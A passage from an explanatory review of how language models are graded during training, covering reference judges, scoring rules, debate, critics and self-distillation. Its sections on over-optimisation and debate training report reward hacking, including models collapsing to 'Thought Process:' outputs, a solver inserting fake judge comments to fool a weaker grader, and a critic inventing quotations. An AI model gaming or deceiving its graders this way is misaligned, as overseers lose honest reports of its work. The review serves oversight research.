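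For some tasks, a reference can do more harm than good. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked judges to find errors in summaries of news articles. When the judges could see the article, a much larger share of their complaints pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement, presumably because the judges mistook harmless differences between the summaries for errors. References did help on questions with a single right answer.

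A model will adapt to a judge's requirements about form if it can. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with a checker that rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer correctly in Chinese. Training took longer but still worked, because the model could avoid being wrongly rejected while still giving correct answers.

### Rewards for resembling the reference

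Some rewards measure similarity to the reference directly. The simplest count shared words. If the reference is "The bridge closed because of high winds", the wrong answer "The bridge closed because of high tides" shares six of its seven words, while the correct answer "Strong gusts shut the crossing" shares one. Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found embeddings worked well for grading simple yes-or-no questions but not more complex ones.

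A judge can also score how closely a model's reasoning resembles a reference. In *AWPO* (2025), a model learns to use tools, and a judge compares its reasoning with a reference written by GPT-4o. The reasoning path counts for 35% of the grade, so a model that chooses the right tools for different but valid reasons could lose marks.

Another reward is the probability that the model itself assigns to the reference answer after writing its reasoning. This needs no judge, because the training program can read the probability from the model. It also doesn't restrict how the model reasons. But if the reference is "1/2", a model that would have written "0.5" gets a low score for a correct answer.

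These rewards encourage the model to copy the reference because they distinguish between equally correct answers. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the people who write the references choose the first 70% of the time. A perfect correctness grader would give both answers a reward of 1, so the model would have no reason to prefer either. If the reward is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, a model that always gives the first answer scores 0.7 on average, and one that gives each answer half the time scores 0.5. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, the best policy is to give the first answer 70% of the time. The logarithmic reward is a proper scoring rule, but it rewards accurate predictions of the reference, including its wording and mistakes.

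When the reference is wrong, a correctness verdict can also reward a model for copying it, but only for copying its conclusion. A similarity reward also pushes the model to copy the reference's vocabulary, length and method, even when the reference is entirely correct.

### Proper scoring for text

A proper scoring rule needs a probability and an outcome, and an essay provides neither. Lu and colleagues deal with this by splitting the text into points. Their example is peer grading, where a student reviews another student's homework and the instructor's review serves as the ground truth. The method has three steps:

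1. A language model summarises the instructor's reviews of an assignment into a list of possible points, such as "the base case is wrong".
2. For each point, a language model decides whether the student's review agrees, disagrees or doesn't mention it.
3. A proper scoring rule compares the student's position on each point with the instructor's. If the review doesn't mention a point, the method treats it as a forecast equal to how often that point is true.

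Suppose the base case is wrong in 30% of submissions. Under one of the rules in the paper, the scores are as follows.

| Student's review | Base case is wrong | Base case is right | Average with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is wrong | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Says it is right | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

A student who knows the base case is wrong scores 1 by saying so, but one who hasn't checked it gains nothing by inventing a criticism. The method still works if the language model mistakes agreement for disagreement, or the reverse, less than half the time. When a language model scores reviews directly instead, invented comments can get a higher expected score, according to earlier work that Lu and colleagues cite.

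Proper scoring rules can still give too little weight to the points people think matter. Lu and colleagues therefore choose the proper rule whose scores come closest to the instructor's, which gives more weight to the points the instructor cares about.

The guarantee assumes that a student either knows the answer to a point or knows nothing about it, but real beliefs are often in between. A student who thinks there is a 40% chance that the base case is wrong expects a score of 0.57 for flatly saying that it is wrong and 0.50 for staying silent. This version of the rule therefore discourages making things up but rewards overconfidence. A language model could instead state a probability for each point, which an ordinary proper scoring rule could score. But if another model's review replaces the instructor's, the highest-scoring text is again a prediction of that model's review.

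### When the score rises and quality falls

Training a model against an imperfect grader usually improves its answers at first. If training continues, the grader's score keeps rising, but the answers' true quality stops improving and then falls. This is reward over-optimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023).

Suppose a judge overrates stories that end with a twist. If only 2% of stories have one, the judge is still a good guide to quality. But training makes twists more common because they score well. Once every story has one, the model can only raise its score by finding something else the judge overrates.

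A judge can accept bad answers even when it has a reference answer to compare them with. Gupta and Joshi describe one such judge that tended to accept answers with a phrase that sounded like the start of reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another experiment with a judge that had reference answers, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In a controlled test, training with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced a model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When including the word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to do it.

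One remedy is to keep correcting the grader as the model changes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this by having Qwen3-8B write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans for AI safety experiments. Another copy of each model did the routine grading, and a stronger Claude model acted as an expert with limited time. The expert regularly assessed some of the model's latest outputs, and the researchers used these assessments to update the routine grader.

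The table shows how much of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores each method achieved.

| Everyday grader | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated by rewriting its instructions | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's written assessments | 80–100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning matched direct training's full improvement in stories with a third as many expert assessments, and achieved about 80% of it with a twentieth as many. The expert's explanations mattered as well as the scores. A grader trained only on the scores became a poor guide within 200 training steps of each update.

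Ye and Benton also derive a rough condition for when the next small step of training will help:

change in expert's average score ≈ step size × average of (expert's score × everyday grader's advantage)

The advantages for each question average zero, so the right-hand side is positive when the two graders tend to prefer the same answers. This agreement declines as training moves the model towards answers the graders disagree on, so a grader that passed a test before training may fail it later. Even positive agreement wasn't always enough in practice.

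The expert was also a language model, and the researchers measured success by its scores. The experiment therefore shows how to keep a cheap grader in agreement with a better one, but not whether the better one is right. Even training directly on the expert's scores eventually made the outputs repetitive, and the researchers had to stop the training manually.

### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano's condition for informed oversight is that the grader should know whatever the model knows about its own answer. Otherwise the model could score well with an answer it has good reason to think is bad. This is the nested-information condition applied to text and actions instead of probabilities.

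Kumar and colleagues give an example of the condition failing. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The model had retrieved three passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but it replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge could also see the passages, it spotted the mistake. Training with a judge that sees only the reply would reward a model for cautious-sounding replies that ignore the evidence.

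A more capable judge didn't make up for missing source passages. The researchers measured how well three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, separated sound statements from unsupported ones. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the passages and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them, where 0.5 is chance.

Feedback from an uninformed judge can make answers worse. In one test, a model had to satisfy a list of constraints, such as a word limit, and then revise its answer. After feedback from a judge that couldn't see the constraints, the share of the constraints it satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. The share rose to 87% when the researchers just told the model to revise, and to 90% when they gave it a correct list of its failures. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested from the study's theory met the standard they had set in advance.

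The easiest part of the condition to meet is giving the judge the same full instructions, retrieved documents and tool results that the model had. The judge may not need to read all the source material, since the most relevant 11% preserved 98% of its ability to find errors.

Knowledge the model gained in training is harder to share with a judge. A model may detect that its argument resembles a known fallacy, or that its code fails in a rare case, without reporting either. Using a copy of the model as the judge gives the judge the same background knowledge, and the developer can also provide a solution or tools. But a judge may fail to use these resources, and a copy may be biased towards its own work. Zhou and colleagues found that privileged information made their judge less prone to favour long answers but didn't reduce its preference for its own answers. That preference could account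 for 43% of the judge's errors without the extra information and 45% with it.

As with forecasts, the judge doesn't need the model's information if it has decisive evidence of its own. A judge that can run the code on every possible input will find the rare failure regardless of what information the model had. The condition is therefore hardest to meet for work such as research plans, where no such test exists and the model may have worked on the problem far longer than the judge can.

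## Critics and debaters that inform the grader

For work such as research plans, a developer may be unable to find a grader that is better informed than the model being graded. The developer can instead train another model to look for mistakes in the answer and show the grader what it finds. Even if the grader starts out less informed than the graded model, it is better informed by the time it grades the answer.

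Using critics and debaters to inform a grader depends on faults being easier to check than to find. A reviewer might need a day to find the line that crashes a program, but only a minute to confirm it once somebody points it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases a training method on this idea. Two models take turns making short statements, a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one model's gain is the other's loss. OpenAI illustrates the method with the question of where to go on holiday. If a model recommends Alaska, the user can't easily tell whether anywhere else would be better. But if a rival model recommends Bali, the Alaska model can object that the user's passport won't arrive in time, which is easy to check.

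### Critics for summaries and code

In the simplest version, a single critic informs the grader. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) traces this approach to Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were also harder to criticise.

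OpenAI's CriticGPT did the same for computer code in 2024. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on his work at OpenAI, Leike (2024) explains that people inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded them. OpenAI then trained a critic to point out such flaws. The critic missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT, though the test bugs came from the same process as the training bugs. In a harder test, people tried to tell working programs from broken ones without running them. Those with the critic's help did slightly better on average, but the difference could have been chance, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'".

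Critics also report errors that don't exist. A critic that flags errors more readily finds more real ones but raises more false alarms. If the grader relies on the critic, training rewards bad work whose errors the critic missed and penalizes good work for errors it doesn't contain.

### A critic trained on planted errors

Human-made bugs are expensive, and they may not resemble the mistakes of newer models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, short for self-play critic, use a model to plant the errors instead. They take two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and give both some initial training on human-labelled examples. One copy, the "sneaky generator", then plants errors in mathematical reasoning, and the other hunts for them:

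1. Other models solve maths problems step by step, and the program picks a correct step at random.
2. The sneaky generator chooses one of five kinds of error and rewrites the step to contain it.
3. The program checks that the change does real damage. A model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does.
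4. The critic reads the problem and the solution so far, then writes a short critique and a verdict on the step.
5. If the critic catches the error, it gains a point and the generator loses one. If the critic misses it, the points go the other way.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both copies. The critic also trains on correct steps, so it can't win by objecting to everything.

The third step relies on ground truth. People don't have to label each step, but the program must know the right final answer. The game also depends on this check. When the researchers stopped penalising the generator for harmless changes, only 12.1% of its changes did real damage, compared with 21.5% before any self-play.

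The table shows the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, and its two kinds of success on another test, PRM800K.

| Critic | ProcessBench accuracy | PRM800K errors caught | PRM800K correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8% | 81.6% | 24.1% |
| After initial training | 70.8% | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| After one round of self-play | 76.8% | 86.1% | 59.4% |
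| After two rounds | 77.7% | 76.9% | 74.8% |

The first round of self-play made the critic flag more steps as wrong, and the second made it flag fewer. False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where most steps are correct. If 10% of a model's steps were wrong, the final critic would flag about 77 real errors and 227 correct steps in every 1,000, so about three-quarters of its objections would be false. The critic can still be useful when a false alarm does little harm. A larger model's score on a maths test rose from 78.0% to 83.0% when it redid the steps the critic rejected.

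The generator and critic also have to be fairly evenly matched. After the first round, the generator fooled the critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games reduced the critic's accuracy to 72.0%. The second-round improvement came from pitting the new generator against the older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

Several projects in 2026 use similar games. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), one model plants invented claims and another learns to detect them. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) has a model corrupt part of its own reasoning and then learn to recover. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains a critic to be right when other models are wrong. The main part of its training signal is

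2 × (critic's correctness − share of answering models that are correct)

where correctness is 1 or 0. A correct critic gets 0.5 if three of four models were already right, but 1.5 if only one was. This formula also needs the correct answer.

### When opposed rewards favour honesty

Without an answer key, the judge has to decide who wins. Suppose the judge accepts a true objection with probability t and a false one with probability f, and the critic objects to every answer. A right answer then survives with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability 1 − t. So the graded model gains t − f on average by being right, which is the quantity J from the previous section. As long as true objections are easier to defend than false ones, the graded model is rewarded on average for being right, even if the critic is dishonest.

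Making the critic honest is harder. If it earns a point whenever the judge rejects the answer, it expects to earn f by making a false objection and nothing by conceding, so it will always object. A fine for failed objections can fix this. Suppose the critic loses c points if the judge dismisses its objection and gets zero if it concedes. A critic that knows whether the answer is right then does best by being honest if

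f / (1 − f) < c < t / (1 − t)

With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, any fine between 0.43 and 4 works. If the judge can't tell true objections from false ones, t equals f and no fine works.

One reason t may be low is that the critic can't locate the fault. A debater might defend a false claim with a hundred plausible steps, one of them wrong. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step fails, and a random guess would be right only 1% of the time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) says such arguments put debate's early promise in doubt. It credits a newer design, prover-estimator debate, with progress. In that design, the opponent gives each step a probability instead of having to name the faulty one.

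The right verdict can also come with a misleading explanation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debate may establish a true claim while steering how the judge interprets the evidence or decides later questions.

### Predicting what the judge will think later

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) uses an adversary differently. The graded model predicts what a judge will believe after hearing more arguments. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is:

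1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments so far, then forecasts the judge's final probability of "yes".
2. The adversary adds an argument that it expects to change the forecast as much as possible.
3. The two repeat this until the forecast stops changing or they reach a set number of rounds.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a probability.

Training rewards the predictor for forecasts close to the judge's final probability and rewards the adversary for the size of each change it causes. The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

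Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe. The predictor forecasts 0.7, and the adversary points out that the design assumes dry ground, which lowers the forecast to 0.3. The adversary then finds a drainage plan in an appendix, which raises it to 0.8. If nothing else changes the judge's mind, a well-trained predictor will forecast 0.8 from the start.

The reference is therefore the same judge at a later point, when it is better informed. If the judge reasons well and ends up with all the predictor's evidence, the predictor scores best by reporting its own belief. But the adversary chooses arguments for their effect on the judge, whether or not they are true. If a false argument convinces the judge and no later argument corrects it, the predictor scores best by forecasting the judge's mistake. Hubinger acknowledges this danger and suggests letting the adversary question and inspect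 earlier versions of itself to expose their lies.

The adversary must also choose each argument without regard to later ones. An adversary that planned ahead could move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.1 with a misleading half-truth, then to 0.9 with the rest of the evidence. Those changes total 1.2, while telling the whole truth at once would move the forecast by only 0.4.

A commenter on Hubinger's post argues that debate can handle harder questions than market making. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, one side states the total and the totals of the two halves, and the other side picks the half it disputes. After ten rounds, they are arguing about a single number the judge can look up. In market making, the judge has to work out the sum with about a thousand additions. The adversary could instead quote the predictor's forecasts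 for the two halves, but then the judge would have to trust numbers it can't check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, in theory, a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate even when the task is complex.

There is little experimental evidence on market making. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) shows in a toy version that open models can play the roles, but it leaves out the training.

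### Measuring the reward for honesty

Most debate experiments measure how often the judge reaches the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong test of a training method. A judge that believes whatever the model says will have high accuracy as long as the model is usually truthful, but the model would score just as well by lying.

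They propose the agent score difference, which compares what a model earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for the false one:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the model argues for it, and p(false) is the same for the false answer. The two come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29. If the judge accepts whatever the model argues, the two probabilities are equal and the difference is zero.

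The researchers tested the measure on 100 school maths problems, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and stronger models made the arguments. Some of the stronger models had a calculator, but the judge never did. The results use Brier scores instead of logarithms, so the maximum is 2.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge decides alone | 1.24 |
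| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Judge questions one advocate | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Judge reads a debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

For a judge alone or in a simultaneous debate, this score is 4p − 2, where p is the average probability given to the true answer. So the best debate format raised p only from about 0.81 to 0.86. The judge did strikingly poorly when it could question a single advocate, which apparently persuaded it of wrong answers. In debates, more persuasive models had more to gain from telling the truth, which is encouraging if it continues as models improve.

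The averages combine models with and without calculators, so they don't show how much the calculators mattered. The models also argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, and nobody trained them on the scores, so the experiment measures the incentive to be honest but not how a model would respond to it.

### When debate helps the judge

Debate helps most clearly when the debaters can see something the judge can't. In earlier reading-comprehension experiments, debaters who could quote a hidden passage helped the judge, but they helped less when the judge could read the passage too. Training can strengthen the effect. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters raised judge accuracy by four percentage points, and that training a single advocate produced no such gain.

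Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case in which the judge sees everything. A strong model solved coding or logic problems and argued for its answer, and in some runs a critic said whether it agreed. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

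| Debater and judge | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero. In both cases the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account of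 the project that adds maths problems, also finds that the judge must be above a minimum level of ability for debate to help.

People may benefit from debate in cases where weak models don't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while people who heard a single advocate did not improve. Weighted group voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

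The human result is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% accuracy is still a poor training signal when guessing gives 50%. If the judge is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers, J is only 0.15.

Judges can also debate among themselves, but this method gives worse results. In *SLMJury* (2026), no group of small judges did better by debating than its strongest member did alone. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the advising models work together, instead of competing, to reduce their disagreement to points a weak judge can check. It reports that judge accuracy improved by an average of 12.9%.

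### Training against a critic

Grading a model's current answers more accurately may not lead to better answers after training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve competition-style maths problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each final answer was right. The solver's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

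Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments made to look as if they came from the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when the solver trained on the correct answers. The stability is more valuable than the modest two-point gain, because a developer without ground truth can't tell when to stop training.

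The critic did not become honest. It was told to confirm correct solutions, but its reward came only from rejections, and by late in training it rarely conceded. With a deliberately weakened judge, it made up quotations from the solution. The solver still became more accurate, as expected when true objections succeed more often than false ones. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers capped critiques at 150 words or fewer. They expect models to learn to exploit the judge unless designers add restrictions like this.

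It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training in 2026 by generating many solutions and selecting those the judge rated highest. On coding questions, this lowered accuracy, but adding an untrained critic prevented the drop. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic not trained alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Both results could be right, because choosing among 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a judge than a full training run does. Arcadia's main test also had only 28 questions.

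The DeepMind researchers also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, as determined by the real answers. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its task. Apparently the judge was too noisy and hard to persuade. This problem may be worse for research plans and policy advice, where a judge has less to check an objection against. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

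## Training a model to copy a teacher that has seen the answer

A judge or critic with a worked solution usually gives one verdict on a whole answer. Developers can get more detailed feedback from the same solution by showing it to a second copy of the graded model, the teacher, and training the first copy, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Researchers call this on-policy self-distillation. It is "self-distillation" because the teacher and student are copies of the same model, and "on-policy" because the student trains on answers it wrote itself. At the start of training, the teacher's only advantage over the student is that it has seen the solution.

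### How the method works

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method's first months, describe the procedure for a maths problem:

1. The student reads the problem and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the student from before training, reads the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to reason for itself.
3. At each position in the student's answer, the program records the probability that the teacher and the student each give to every possible next token. The teacher writes nothing of its own.
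4. The training algorithm adjusts the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

Write T_n(v) for the probability that the teacher gives to token v at position n, and S_n(v) for the student's. For an answer of N tokens,

loss = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_v T_n(v) log [T_n(v) / S_n(v)]

The inner sum is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and large when the student gives little probability to tokens the teacher favours. In practice, the program caps each token's contribution so that no single token dominates.

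The method is attractive because every token gets its own feedback. In the experiments that introduced it, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens for each problem and learned only whether each was right. With self-distillation, the model wrote one answer of at most 1,024 tokens and did about as well on competition maths. The saving in computing time is smaller than these figures suggest, because in one comparison at an equal budget, each training step took 20.6 seconds with self-distillation and 11.2 with reinforcement learning. A related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), can show the teacher feedback on the student's attempt, such as the error message from running its code.

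### The student learns an average

The loss has two parts:

Σ T log (T/S) = Σ T log T − Σ T log S

The student can't affect the first part. The second is the cross-entropy score with the teacher as the reference, so minimising the loss means maximising that score. The best report under the cross-entropy score is the reference's expected forecast. The student therefore does best by giving each token the average of the probabilities the teacher would give it, taken over everything the student can't see:

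best S(v) = E[ T(v) | what the student sees ]

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved this for agents that choose actions. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove it for language models and show what happens to the rest of the loss:

average loss = average divergence of the teacher from its own average + average divergence of that average from the student

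Training can reduce only the last term. The other term measures how much the teacher's behaviour depends on the hidden information, and a student without that information can't copy this dependence.

When the student is learning to state a probability, the average of the teacher's probabilities is what a developer wants it to learn, because by the martingale property that average is the student's honest belief. For example, a student might copy a teacher that has tomorrow's weather report. If it rains after 70% of the days that look like this one to the student, the student learns to give rain a probability of 0.7.

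Averaging courses of action can produce a bad plan. A guide who knows which of two paths leads to the village takes it without opening a map. A walker who copies the guide's average behaviour doesn't open the map either, and so picks a path at random.

### The imitation gap

Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's behaviour and what the student learns from copying it. Their main example is a game with at least three doors. The first door has a combination lock whose code never changes, and opening it earns 1 point. The other doors are unlocked. Opening one of them, chosen at random in each game, earns 2 points, and opening any of the rest loses 2 points.

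A player who doesn't know where the prize is should learn the code and take the certain point. A teacher who knows always goes straight to the prize. The student who copies this teacher opens one of the unlocked doors at random, and with N doors its expected score is

−2 (N − 3) / (N − 1)

With four doors this is −0.67, and with more doors it approaches −2.

Averaging removes what the teacher does differently from game to game, here the choice of door, but keeps what it does every time, here ignoring the lock. Further training on the actual score may not fix this, because the student must first stop ignoring the lock and then guess the code. If the code has six digits, a random guess succeeds one time in a million.

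Another of their examples is a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the student can see only a short distance. Copying the teacher makes the student step left or right at random until an end comes into view. If each end is ten steps away and the student can see one step ahead, the student needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal. A student that walked one way, and turned round if the goal wasn't there, would need 19 on average.

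### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng and colleagues prove that a teacher can succeed every time and still teach the student nothing. In their construction, an answer is a string of T bits and is correct if all the bits are the same. The student picks each bit independently, with 0 and 1 equally likely, so its chance of success is 2^(1−T), or about one in 500,000 for 20 bits.

The teacher's extra information is the student's own finished answer. At every position, the teacher gives a probability of 1 to the last bit of that answer. An answer the teacher wrote this way would always succeed, because all its bits would match. But the student has to choose each bit without knowing what its last one will be, and that last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Averaged over both cases, the teacher gives 0 and 1 a probability of 50% each, as the student already does. The loss therefore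 stays at log 2, or 0.69 per bit, and training doesn't change the student.

The student could have succeeded every time by writing only zeros. It would also have learned to succeed by training on answers the teacher wrote, because the bits in each of those answers all match, so the student would have learned to repeat the first one. The failure comes from scoring the student's own random strings, where the earlier bits don't predict the last.

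The example is artificial, because the teacher sees the student's future instead of a solution. But it shows that a teacher's success rate is a poor guide to its usefulness. Feng and colleagues offer a better one. Let Q(v) be the probability that the student, continuing without help, finishes correctly after writing token v. Moving towards the teacher's average is worthwhile at that point if

Σ_v [average T(v) − S(v)] × Q(v) > 0

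Suppose the student has made a mistake and writes "wait" with probability 0.3. Its chance of finishing correctly is 0.6 if it writes the word and 0.4 if it doesn't. A teacher with the solution has little need to reconsider, so its average probability for "wait" might be 0.05. The sum is then −0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = −0.05, so copying the teacher makes the student worse. As with the code for the locked door, the student learns to skip a step that helps it because the teacher has no use for that step.

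### Fewer doubts and fewer right answers

Kim, Luo and colleagues found this pattern in real models (*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, 2026). They took 100 maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 could solve only some of the time. They had the model answer them with different amounts of help and counted how often it used ten words that usually express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

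| What the model saw | Share correct | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the fall from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from the answers being about one-seventh as long, but the words also became rarer, dropping from about 14 per thousand tokens to 4.7.

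Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model in two separate runs, each on 800 correct answers that the model had written itself. It had written the answers for one run without help and those for the other with the full solution in view. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four sets of competition problems.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
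| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| 800 unguided answers | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| 800 solution-guided answers | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct, so a grader that checked only the results would have accepted both sets. The guided answers were harmful because they showed a way of working that succeeds only when the model already has the solution. But they averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 12,000 for the unguided ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer doubts from the effect of much less working.

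On-policy training did similar damage. When the SDPO teacher saw the full solution, the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% of its starting value, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. The fall was smaller when the teacher saw the solution without its reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, another open model, lost 12% of its accuracy, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost 46%. The training loss in these runs was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to forward KL, so the averaging formula doesn't apply exactly.

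One AIME problem shows what can go wrong. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, with each row and column read as a number, the rows add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The self-distilled model found that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and answered 1,000. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept checking, found that the digits in the top row must also add up to 8, and correctly answered 45.

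To test whether the missing words were a cause of the harm or just a symptom, Kim and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for the ten words, even in correct answers. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with self-distillation. This is good evidence that discouraging doubt can do harm, but not that the loss of doubt explains all the harm. A penalty on "wait" and "check" probably also discourages the useful work that follows them. When the teacher was asked to express more uncertainty, its doubt words rose only from 8.8 to 31.4 per answer, and the student still got much worse.

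In chemistry, by contrast, self-distillation made answers shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues think this is because the chemistry data has only six main types of problem, and the test questions are of the same types. A student who has practised a type many times has less need to stop and reconsider. When the researchers varied the number of maths problems used in training, self-distillation quickly did well on up to 128 of them but fell behind reinforcement learning at 512. On unseen competition problems, it left the model worse than before training at every training-set size they tried.

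### Gains without a solution

When a student improves by copying a teacher that has seen the solution, the solution may not be the cause. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) isolated the solution's effect by also training students with a teacher that saw no solution.

This only works because many recent models can either write out long reasoning before answering or answer directly. Zhang and colleagues had the student practise in direct mode while the teacher scored its answers in reasoning mode, as in the founding work. Even without a solution, the two modes give different probabilities, so the student has something to copy. If both copies had the same prompt and mode, the loss would start at zero.

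They wrote the solution to each of 5,319 maths problems in six forms, which all ended with the same answer but showed different amounts of reasoning. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B after 100 training steps. The test used 384 new problems with reasoning mode on, and the model solved about 80% of them before this training.

| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | Gain in points |
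|---|---|---|
| No solution | 0 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 |
| The right answer only | 13 | 2.41 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| The complete original reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

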